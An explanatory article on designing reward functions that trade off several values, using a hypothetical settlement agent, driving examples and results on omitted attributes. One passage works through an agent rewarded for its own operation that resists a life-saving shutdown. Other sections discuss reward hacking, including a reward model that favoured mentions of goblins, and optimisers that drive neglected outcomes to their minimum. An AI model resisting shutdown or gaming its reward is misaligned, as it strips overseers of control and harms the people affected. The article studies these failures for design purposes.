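# Designing reward functions that trade off several values

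## What a reward function is and why it has several parts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. That number is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. Researchers have rewarded walking robots for forward motion and game-playing programs for winning. Somebody has to write the rule, or choose the data from which a program will learn it. For a game, the rule can be very short. Most other tasks are harder to reduce to a short rule. People who run a hospital, a reservoir or a town, for example, care about several kinds of outcome at once. The agent still receives one number per step, so the designer must decide how much each outcome contributes to it.

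### States, actions, rewards and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is the part of its situation that matters for choosing an action, in this case only whether its battery is high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to base and recharge. The robot receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. This is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state, the action and its outcome, not on earlier history.

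A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Two candidates are "always search" and "search on a high battery, recharge on a low one". Suppose a successful search brings in two cans, half of all searches on a high battery leave it low, and one in five searches on a low battery drains it completely. The robot that always searches then earns an average of 9 points every 7 steps, or 1.29 per step. The robot that recharges earns 4 points every 3 steps, or 1.33 per step, so recharging is slightly better. With a rescue penalty of 2 instead of 3, always searching would earn 1.43 per step, and a well-trained robot would keep searching until its battery died and people had to rescue it. Even this simple reward has two parts, cans and rescues, and the penalty sets how many cans offset one rescue.

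The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Four steps with rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 2 give a return of 6 when the discount factor γ is 1 and about 5.26 when γ is 0.9. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) says that discounting keeps the return finite when a run has no end and favours agents that get results sooner. At γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps scores 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps scores 0.84. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. When rewards stand for things like deaths, choosing γ is also a choice about values. If each step is a year and γ is 0.95, a death twenty years from now counts about 36% as much as a death today.

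### One number per step, one judgement per run

Designers mostly have opinions about whole runs, for instance that a drive was quick and nobody got hurt. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a utility function, which scores a complete run, from a reward function, which scores a single step. Without discounting, the utility of a run is the sum of its rewards. A policy's score is its expected utility, the average over the runs it might produce. Control engineers reverse the sign and minimise a cost function. Knox and colleagues argue mostly at the level of runs because they find the consequences of a utility function easier to analyse than those of a per-step reward.

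A sensible-looking reward can fail to add up to the utility the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer wants a robot to get out of a maze quickly. A reward of −1 per step makes the return equal to minus the number of steps, so a faster escape always earns a higher return. A reward of +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, gives every run that ends in escape a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand. Sutton and Barto use this second reward in an exercise where the robot trains for a while without improving and the student has to work out why.

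Averaging over runs can also hide a difference between policies. A policy that always leaves 90 of 100 people alive has the same average number of survivors as one that saves everyone nine times in ten and nobody the tenth time. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) distinguish designs that compute the utility of each run and then average from designs that average the outcomes first. They use medical treatment as an example of the first kind, since each patient experiences only one outcome. A utility function that adds a heavy penalty for losing everyone distinguishes the two survival policies only if the designer applies it to each run before averaging.

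### Driving as a task with many attributes

An attribute is one kind of outcome that the designer cares about. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. They also list effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the government body that maintains the road, and the climate. The people with a stake in the result range from passengers and taxi companies to regulators and local residents, and driving culture varies by region. Knox and colleagues therefore think ideal reward design might need many reward functions for the same kind of car.

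There is some evidence that long reward functions train badly. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) worked with a popular driving reward that sums many terms, such as progress, position and orientation. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, failed to optimise that reward once they enlarged the batches of experience from which it learns. They switched to a reward based mainly on the share of the route completed and reached a driving score of 64 on a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, far ahead of reinforcement-learning methods with more complex rewards. The simpler reward still accounts for other attributes of driving, because an infraction either ends the run or reduces the route-completion reward by a multiplier. The result is therefore evidence against adding many terms that hint at how to drive, but much weaker evidence against the idea that driving has several attributes.

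Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers usually combine several goals into one reward, using a reservoir as an example. The operators want hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. An engineer attaches a reward or penalty to each, trains the agent, watches what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-off to engineers, who end up guessing the preferences of, say, a government. A single number also makes the agent's decisions hard to explain. If a household robot smashes a vase, its owner might learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate scores, the owner could see that swerving meant a 0.5% higher chance of running into the family dog, and could then dispute either that estimate or the priority given to avoiding the dog.

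### Three plans for a settlement

In a made-up example, an agent manages a settlement of 100 people and has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | People left alive | Wellbeing (out of 10) | Wealth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99 | 5 | $20,000 |
| Balanced | 97 | 7 | $40,000 |
| Growth | 90 | 6 | $80,000 |

Cautious is best on survival, Balanced on wellbeing and Growth on wealth. A fourth plan that left 95 people alive with wellbeing 6 and $35,000 each would be easy to reject, because Balanced is better on all three attributes. One plan dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A plan is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative dominates it, and the set of all such plans is the Pareto front. The same definitions apply to policies. All three plans in the table are Pareto-efficient, so dominance does not determine which one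 to choose.

Keeney and Raiffa (1993) describe this as the common situation in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*. They write that the remaining question is how much of one objective the decision maker would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. The answer is a trade-off rate, and any reward function that ranks the three plans implies something about that rate, even if nobody wrote it down. Ranking Growth above Balanced means accepting seven more deaths and one point less wellbeing for an extra $40,000 per person. In a weighted sum, that means one life counts for less than about $5,700 of wealth per person. Rewarding survival alone selects Cautious and sets a rate at which no amount of money makes up for a death. Scoring all three plans equally would mean that the gains and losses exactly cancel. A ranking of three plans only puts bounds on the rate, while the weights determine its exact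 value.

Not everyone accepts that such a rate must exist. Sutton and Barto's chapter states the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward excludes values that cannot be compared at all and values with no common scale. No single reward can represent the view of a settler who thinks that nine lives and $60,000 a head cannot be ranked against each other. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that one reward can stand for "weighted combinations of objectives", among much else. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies directly to them and disputes that methods built on a single reward are the more general ones.

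### Where the approach comes from

The practice of combining several attributes into one score comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make complicated choices. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with multiple objectives* (1976) covers multi-attribute utility theory, the theory of functions that take the levels of several attributes and return one number, which is higher for preferred outcomes. Under uncertainty, the best option is the one with the highest expected number. This follows from axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out earlier.

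Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divided the work into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. He called the preferences the weakest link. His own attempts to quantify preferences included interviews with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood expire. In an earlier study he described, researchers asked twenty US Air Force pilots how cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel affect the safety of a landing. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations and compared the pilot's choices with those implied by the fitted function. Keeney (1975), in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, built a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity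 generated.

Reinforcement learning added a way to search for the policy that scores highest, which makes a mistake in the scoring more serious. A decision analyst scores a short list of plans, and a person reads the scores before anyone acts on them, whereas an agent in training explores policies that nobody listed. A trade-off rate that ranks Cautious, Balanced and Growth sensibly may still give its top score to another plan that no one in the settlement would have proposed.

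### The designer's decisions, in order

Knox and colleagues divide the design of a utility function into two tasks, identifying and quantifying the attributes and then combining them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a more detailed process. The designer starts from the objectives of a task, derives measurable quantities called outcome variables, drops the redundant ones, and fits weights by asking a person which of two hypothetical runs is better. Counting the steps before and after these, the designer of the settlement's agent has six decisions to make.

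1. Which outcomes count. Survival, wellbeing and wealth are on the list, and the designer might add fairness among the settlers or harm to their neighbours.
2. How to measure each one. Wellbeing out of 10 could come from a survey or from health records, and the two may disagree. (Keeney used the word "attribute" for the measuring scale itself, which is closer to Shi and Knox's outcome variable.)
3. What weight each attribute gets, and so how much wealth or wellbeing makes up for a death.
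4. How to combine them. The designer can add the weighted attributes, multiply them, or set a minimum that no gain elsewhere can offset.
5. How to check the result before training, for instance by comparing its ranking of sample runs with people's own. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure the fit between a utility function and the interests of the people it affects.
6. How to train the agent, and how to find out whether its behaviour matches the reward function.

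The order is not strict. A weight has no definite meaning until the designer has decided how to combine the parts of the reward, and Shi and Knox assume a weighted sum before they fit any weights. They do this partly because a weighted sum is easy to interpret and their method of choosing which questions to ask works only for that form.

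## Choosing which outcomes to reward and how to measure them

The designer of the settlement's agent started with survival, wellbeing and wealth as the attributes. The settlers would more likely ask for clean water, a clinic, steady work and protection from fire. Some of these matter for their own sake and some only for what they lead to. A reward function that doesn't distinguish between the two can count one benefit twice, or reward a method even when it fails to produce the result.

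### From stated aims to fundamental objectives

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney calls an objective fundamental if it matters in itself, as life and health do. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve a fundamental one. To tell them apart, the designer asks why anybody cares about an aim, then asks the same about the answer. Keeney's example is an oil pipeline. Following safety procedures helps ensure sound construction, which reduces accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and more time in operation, which brings lower repair costs and higher revenue. The questioning stops at deaths, environmental damage, costs and revenue. Keeney would compare pipeline plans on those alone, because giving extra credit for safety procedures would count their benefits twice.

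People can give different final answers to these questions. One settler wants steady work for the wages. Another wants it because a day without work feels wasted, so for that settler work is at least partly a fundamental objective.

People are also bad at listing what they care about, and a reward function gives an agent no reason to protect what they leave out. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people working on their own often miss up to half of the objectives they later call important. According to Keeney, the missing objectives matter about as much as those on the original list. He recommends trying to double the list, then imagining a good or bad option and asking what makes it good or bad. Members of a group should write their lists separately, because in discussion they anchor on each other's ideas.

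Shi and Knox apply the same questioning to driving, and then look for an outcome variable for each fundamental objective.

| Stated aims | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
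| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers feel it when a driver stamps on the brakes.

### Finding something to measure

Shi and Knox consider a set of outcome variables good enough if some calculation on their values comes close to the fundamental objective. They expect three problems. If nothing measurable corresponds to an objective, the designer splits the objective into more concrete parts. If a variable can't be observed during training, the designer substitutes something that causes it. If the agent could game one variable, the designer uses several, chosen so that scoring well on all of them requires roughly the behaviour people wanted.

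*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) lists five properties of a good measure: it should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The paper also distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy measures. For the settlement, a count of deaths is a natural measure of survival, and a ten-point scale for wellbeing is a constructed one. Clinic visits are a fairly indirect proxy for health, because they go up when more people fall ill but also when the clinic opens on Sundays.

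An obvious measure can give the same score to outcomes that people value differently. Knox and colleagues tried defining progress to a destination as the share of the route that a car covers in each step, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. A car that always stops halfway then averages 0.5 per trip, as does a car that completes half its trips and declines to start the others. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes. They suspect that the right measure depends on what the passenger can do at the drop-off point, and therefore on the purpose of the trip, such as buying urgent medicine or a snack at a drug store.

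One measure of an outcome can also improve while another measure of it gets worse. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each collision and how many miles they drive per disengagement, which is when autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that safety drivers who take over at the slightest doubt can make the disengagement figure worse but the collision figure better, because they take over more often and prevent some collisions.

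### Picking a cheap set of variables

By this stage the designer may have more variables than the reward function needs. Shi and Knox propose narrowing them down with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Each variable has a score, which might be higher if the variable is hard to measure or its data are poor. The designer marks the variables that the reward must account for, called demand nodes, and looks for the selection with the lowest total score that covers them all.

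A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers every one of the variable's causes in the graph. If a variable has no causes in the graph, the selection covers it only by including it.

Suppose the settlement's graph has five variables: water quality (cost 4), food supply (3), sickness (5), deaths (2) and reported wellbeing (6). Water and food both affect sickness, and sickness affects both deaths and wellbeing. The demand nodes are deaths and wellbeing. The last column of the table shows what happens if the designer adds an arrow from food directly to wellbeing, because people enjoy eating.

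| Selection | Cost | Covers both demand nodes? | With the extra arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and wellbeing | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Sickness | 5 | Yes | No |
| Water and food | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Sickness and food | 8 | Yes | Yes |

In the original graph, the cheapest choice is to measure only sickness and reward the agent for reducing it. With the extra arrow, the selection must also account for food, and the cheapest choice becomes measuring and rewarding water and food.

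Shi and Knox show that finding the lowest-cost selection is an instance of the well-known minimum cut problem, which is to find the lowest-cost way to stop all flow through a network. Imagine water flowing along the arrows from the variables with no causes to the demand nodes. Each variable is a valve, and its cost is the cost of closing it. A selection covers the demand nodes exactly when closing its valves blocks every route. If one route stayed open, the variable at its start would be outside the selection and have no causes to cover it, so nothing further along that route would be covered either. The cost of a minimum cut equals the largest flow the network can carry when each valve's capacity equals its cost. Standard algorithms compute that quickly, even for large graphs.

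The method depends heavily on the graph. Coverage depends on which arrows exist, not on how strong they are, and it leaves out causes that nobody drew. Some settlers will die in accidents, for example, and an agent rewarded only for low sickness would have no reason to prevent them. Shi and Knox assume that experts, or possibly software, can determine the causal relationships. Where two variables affect each other, as trip time and collisions do, they keep only the arrow from the variable that can be measured first. For designers who don't know all the costs or arrows, they give a rougher procedure that starts from the demand nodes and replaces expensive ones with cheaper causes. They prove that the exact method finds the cheapest cover, but they report no experiments on whether agents behave better with the variables it picks.

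### Measuring outcomes or ways of achieving them

There is a more basic objection to moving up the graph. In the settlement with the extra arrow, the agent would receive rewards for water and food, though the designer cared about deaths and wellbeing. Knox and colleagues give the opposite advice: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They trace it to the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning, and allow exceptions only with a thoughtful justification. (Bradley Knox is an author of both papers.)

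Jerk is a good test case for the disagreement. Shi and Knox do not explain why peak acceleration or jerk should represent collisions. Either measure might detect crashes, since a crash produces a violent spike, or it might warn of them, if drivers who brake and swerve abruptly crash more often. In both cases, a hard stop that prevents a crash would score badly.

A similar conflict arose on a real road in March 2018, when one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the car's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took control. According to the investigation's *Vehicle Automation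 Report*, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. A second later the car was still travelling at 40 mph, and the design then called only for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, because the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise trigger extreme manoeuvres. The delay was a design rule, not the result of a reward function, but a heavy enough penalty on jerk could similarly lead a learning agent to brake gently when it should brake hard.

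Rewarding an upstream variable is most justified when the outcome is rare or dangerous to observe. For example, a car should not have to learn about collisions by having thousands of them on public roads. Collisions are easy to count in a simulator, however, so this justification mostly disappears there. A driving reward can also legitimately include jerk as a measure of discomfort, since Knox and colleagues note that it tends to harm the passenger's experience. A small penalty is enough for that purpose, and it should rarely outweigh a collision.

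### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide an agent towards good behaviour to the rewards for outcomes. Designers do it because outcomes often come late. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a navigation agent that is rewarded only for arriving and so gets no feedback until it reaches the destination by chance. Smaller rewards for getting closer can speed up learning dramatically. But the agent can also learn to run in circles, collecting rewards on the part of each loop that brings it closer to the destination and never arriving.

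Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on autonomous driving and were confident that 13 used shaping, with rewards for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight explicitly separated its shaping rewards from its true ones.

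True attributes can also conflict, since saving fuel can discourage a burst of acceleration that would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that giving up some fuel economy for safety, at the right weights, makes the whole drive better. By contrast, an agent that gives up safety to stay in the centre of the lane gains something nobody wanted for its own sake.

There is a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

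R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R is the original reward and γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the shaping terms add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, shaping changes every policy's return from that start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

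If a robot starts 10 metres from its goal, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus the distance left, it collects 10 points of shaping reward by the time it arrives, whatever route it takes. If it walks 5 metres away and comes back, it loses 5 points and regains them. If the reward were instead 1 point per metre of approach, with no penalty for retreating, the robot would earn 5 points every time it made that detour.

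*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this form and traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack it. The paper also contains a converse: any other change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Roy recounts a later result that helps explain why potentials are harmless. If the potential depends on actions as well as states, shaping changes where learning starts, because it is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each action is.

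The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how fast an agent will find it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally but was much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms. In the driving example, a designer could build a potential from the gap to the car ahead and keep collisions as the outcome. This would give the agent an early signal without making a wide gap valuable in itself.

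### Survival: whose, and for how long

"Keep people alive" does not specify what to measure. Suppose the agent runs the settlement for 20 years. Under an early-loss plan, three of the 100 settlers die at the start. Under a late-loss plan, five die at the start of the final year. The early-loss plan scores higher if the reward counts people alive at the end (97 to 95), but the late-loss plan scores higher if it counts the total years people live during the run (1,995 to 1,940).

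Without discounting, a penalty of 1 per death gives the same ranking as the headcount, and a reward of 1 per living person per year gives the same ranking as the years lived. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, however, five deaths nineteen years away count as only about 1.9, so the penalty per death also favours the late-loss plan. Neither reward includes deaths in year 21 from a well the agent polluted in year 19.

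The designer also has to decide whom to count. If the count covers everyone alive in the settlement, births and new arrivals can offset deaths. If it covers only the original 100, the agent gets no credit for protecting a child born in year 3. Neither count includes people in the next valley.

Rewarding an agent for its own survival can lead it to resist a shutdown that would save lives. An agent rewarded for keeping settlers alive may already have reason to stay switched on, because it can do little for them while switched off. Suppose the designer also rewards its operation directly, giving 1 point a year for each living settler and 5 points a year for the agent's own operation. In the final year, engineers want to switch the agent off to repair a fault that would otherwise kill four settlers at once. Allowing the repair gains 4 points and loses 5, so the agent scores highest by resisting.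 Without the reward for its own operation, it would score highest by cooperating. The penalty for a dead battery in the can-collecting robot's reward is easier to defend, since it can represent the inconvenience to the person who has to rescue the robot.

In *Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-being Based Reward for Intrinsic Motivated Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gao (2016) rewarded agents for their own wellbeing. The reward had a hedonic part, roughly pleasure, and a eudaimonic part, roughly living or functioning well. In several foraging scenarios, agents with a tuned balance of the two performed better than standard agents rewarded for fitness. Gao used these terms to guide learning, so the result is more relevant to reward shaping than to whose wellbeing a settlement should value.

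### Wellbeing: reports, feelings and preferences

Knox and colleagues describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than the passenger would like. The passenger briefly fears that the driver hasn't noticed the need to slow down. The driver has noticed, and the car is never in danger. How much does that moment of fear reduce the passenger's wellbeing?

A moment-by-moment measure of felt experience would register the fear. A satisfaction survey at the end of the ride might miss it. Knox and colleagues add that self-reports are biased and that surveying every ride might be too disruptive. They suggest looking at what passengers do later, such as whether they choose the same service again. That is closer to measuring whether passengers' preferences are satisfied, though a passenger may come back because there is no other service.

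In a settlement, the gaps between these measures could be much wider. Suppose a woman works nights at a job she dislikes to pay for her daughter's schooling. Her felt experience is poor, but her strongest preference is being satisfied. An agent rewarded for felt experience might move her to a pleasant job on lower pay, and her daughter would have to leave school. An agent rewarded for satisfied preferences would leave her in her current job.

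Satisfying people's preferences doesn't always benefit them. A settler may want to drink from a well without knowing that it is polluted. Reported satisfaction is the easiest of the three to measure, but it can overstate how well people are doing, because they get used to hardship and may be reluctant to complain to the system that allocates their housing. Felt experience is harder to measure, since somebody has to ask people how they feel several times a day or infer their feelings from sensors.

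Philosophers have long disagreed about what wellbeing consists in. The designer doesn't have to settle that question but still has to pick a variable, and the agent will then pursue whatever that variable tracks. Using two or three measures shows where they diverge, but the designer then has to decide how much each one counts.

### Wealth: how much, for whom and what for

The Growth plan leaves 90 people with an average of $80,000, or $7.2 million in total. Everyone could have $80,000, or 89 people could have $20,000 each and one person $5.42 million. In the second case, the median settler is exactly as rich as under the Cautious plan, assuming that plan leaves everyone with $20,000. Total and average wealth are the same in both versions of Growth, so a reward must use another measure, such as median wealth or the wealth of the poorest tenth, to distinguish them.

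Average wealth can also rise when people die. If 100 settlers share $4 million, the average is $40,000. If ten of them die and the money stays in the settlement, the average rises to about $44,400. An agent rewarded for wealth per person would therefore gain reward from those deaths, and the survival term would have to outweigh that gain to discourage them.

It is less clear that wealth belongs in the reward function. Most settlers would say they want money so they can have food, medicine and a warm house, and not worry about next winter. By Keeney's test, wealth is therefore a means to survival and wellbeing, and a designer who already rewards those two should leave it out.

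There are two reasons to hesitate before leaving wealth out of the reward. First, according to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision frame is a means in another. Revenue was a fundamental objective for the pipeline, and it might reasonably be one for an agent that manages a company's cash. Second, money left over when a 20-year run ends can pay for medicine in year 21, and no measure of survival or wellbeing during the run will capture that benefit. A sensible compromise is to reward wealth only at the end of the run, as a stand-in for what it will buy later.

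### When two attributes count the same harm

Knox and colleagues give an example of overlap from driving, in which a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties include damage to the car. Only the collision penalty covers harm to people and other property, and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear.

Suppose a crash does $8,000 of damage to the car and $12,000 of harm to others. If the collision penalty covers both and a separate repair penalty counts the car damage again, the agent would accept up to $28,000 of other costs to avoid a $20,000 crash. Cutting the collision penalty by 40% gives the right total for this crash. But if a crash did $100,000 of harm to a cyclist and $500 of damage to the car, the total penalty would then be only $60,800 for $100,500 of harm. No single weight corrects the double counting for every crash. Knox and colleagues suggest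 splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to external objects, and repairs, then removing the repairs because the separate repair penalty already includes them.

Survival and wellbeing can overlap in the same way. Suppose the reward is 10 points per survivor plus the sum of everyone's wellbeing scores. The death of a settler whose wellbeing is 7 then lowers the reward by 17 points. This overcounts the loss if the 10 points were meant to be the full value of a life, but not if they were meant to be the value of being alive, apart from how good the life is. Switching to average wellbeing removes the overlap, but then a death can raise the wellbeing score. If 97 settlers average 7 and one with a score of 3 dies, the average rises slightly.

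A reward function can reasonably penalize one event twice if the event causes two separate harms. For example, a fever hurts a settler and also costs them a month's wages. The lost wages are a separate harm if they would have paid for something the reward function doesn't otherwise measure. But if the wages matter only because they would have made the settler's year more comfortable, and the wellbeing score already covers the whole year, then penalizing the lost wages counts the lost comfort twice.

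Shi and Knox select variables in a way meant to reduce redundancy, and it often will, since one upstream variable can replace several downstream ones. But the cheapest selection can still include both a variable and one of its causes. In the settlement's graph with the extra arrow, if the cost of measuring water rises to 10 and the cost of counting deaths rises to 3, the cheapest selection becomes sickness and food, at a total of 8. A food shortage then reduces the agent's reward both directly and through the sickness it causes. To avoid double counting, the weight on food must reflect only the part of its effect on wellbeing that does not come through sickness.

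## What happens when an outcome is left out or measured badly

Leaving a harm out of a reward function makes the agent indifferent to it, whereas counting it twice makes the agent too careful about it. Omitting wellbeing is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so the agent will give up any amount of wellbeing for the smallest gain in anything that earns reward. This does damage because wellbeing usually takes money, time or land that the agent could use for something else.

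### How optimisation drives down an omitted outcome

Suppose the settlement has $10 million to divide, with $x million going to trade and $y million to a clinic. The true utility, or how good the outcome is by the designer's own standards, is ln x + ln y. The natural logarithm (ln) rises more and more slowly, so each extra dollar spent on either one adds less utility than the one before. The reward function, however, counts only the money spent on trade, x.

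| Trade (x) | Clinic (y) | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | about 0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | about −4.6 |

Reward and true utility rise together up to the even split, so a designer who stopped watching there would think the reward function worked. After that, true utility falls while the reward keeps rising. The last step in the table adds about 0.1 to the reward and lowers true utility by 4.6 points. The agent takes the clinic's budget only because no other money is left.

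This problem arose in managing people before it arose in training agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that strong incentives for one measurable activity can draw a worker's effort away from other valuable ones.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this has to happen. In their model, the designer cares about L attributes, but the reward includes only J of them, where J < L. They make four main assumptions.

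- True utility rises whenever any of the L attributes rises, and the reward rises whenever any of its J attributes does. Both change smoothly, without jumps.
- Resources are limited. Each state of the world has a cost, which also rises with every attribute, and the agent can only reach states within a fixed budget.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The agent keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as it can go.

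If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. As long as clinic spending is above its minimum, cutting it slightly and spending the money on trade would raise the reward, so the reward has not reached its maximum.

Driving an attribute to its minimum is sometimes disastrous, and the main theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every level of true utility, the states that are feasible and at least that good must form a compact set. Here this means roughly that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when fully optimising any incomplete reward takes true utility below any given level, provided the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing benefits from each attribute are usually enough to meet the condition.

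Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer's true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16, and nothing can go below zero. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. On the way, it may pass through 5 on each attribute, where the total is 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their own version with every possible pair of rewarded attributes, and each pair eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

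### When the theorem does not apply

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the result depends heavily on the lower bounds. Suppose a law guarantees the clinic at least $1 million. The agent then stops at (9, 1), with a true utility of 2.20. This is worse than the starting point of (2, 8), but if the starting point had been (0.5, 9.5), with a true utility of 1.56, the incomplete reward would have led to an improvement.

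Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, though omissions can do harm in those cases too. He proposes instead the condition that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimisation then leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing. This version seems to me more useful for a designer, who can ask the settlers whether they would swap the settlement they have for the richest possible one without a clinic.

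The budget assumption, that cutting one attribute always frees resources for another, is false when the attributes support each other. For example, if sick workers sell less, an agent rewarded only for trade has a reason to keep the clinic open. But it will fund the clinic only as far as trade requires, and settlers too old to work may get no treatment.

Even where the theorem applies, the designer may have time to step in, because the theorem describes where optimisation ends and not how soon the damage starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the reward as the world changes, so that it always counts the attributes that currently matter most per unit of cost. At (2, 8), an extra dollar does four times as much good in trade as in the clinic, so the designer rewards trade. At (5, 5), an extra dollar does equal good in either, so the designer stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove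 that this method improves true utility as long as the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly between reviews. Neth replies that the designer would have to measure every attribute's importance, including those left out because nobody could measure them. Switching the agent off when things seem to be getting worse requires less knowledge, but it fails if the harm shows up late or the agent resists.

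### Three faults that need different repairs

A reward function can go wrong by leaving out an attribute, by including every attribute but weighting them wrongly, or by using a measure that stops tracking the attribute it is meant to measure.

A wrong weight can do as much damage as leaving an outcome out. A reward of 2x + y counts both trade (x) and the clinic (y), but each million dollars moved from the clinic to trade gains one point, so the agent closes the clinic. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that some reward function that rises with every attribute people care about will lead a strong enough optimiser to an outcome at least as bad as the Pareto-efficient outcome they like least. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet gives up satisfaction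 entirely to serve more meals. The proof does not show that designers are likely to write such a reward function.

OpenAI ran into the third fault with ChatGPT. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how the company trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and the habit spread when OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models. Changing the weight on nerdiness would not have fixed how the reward model measured it.

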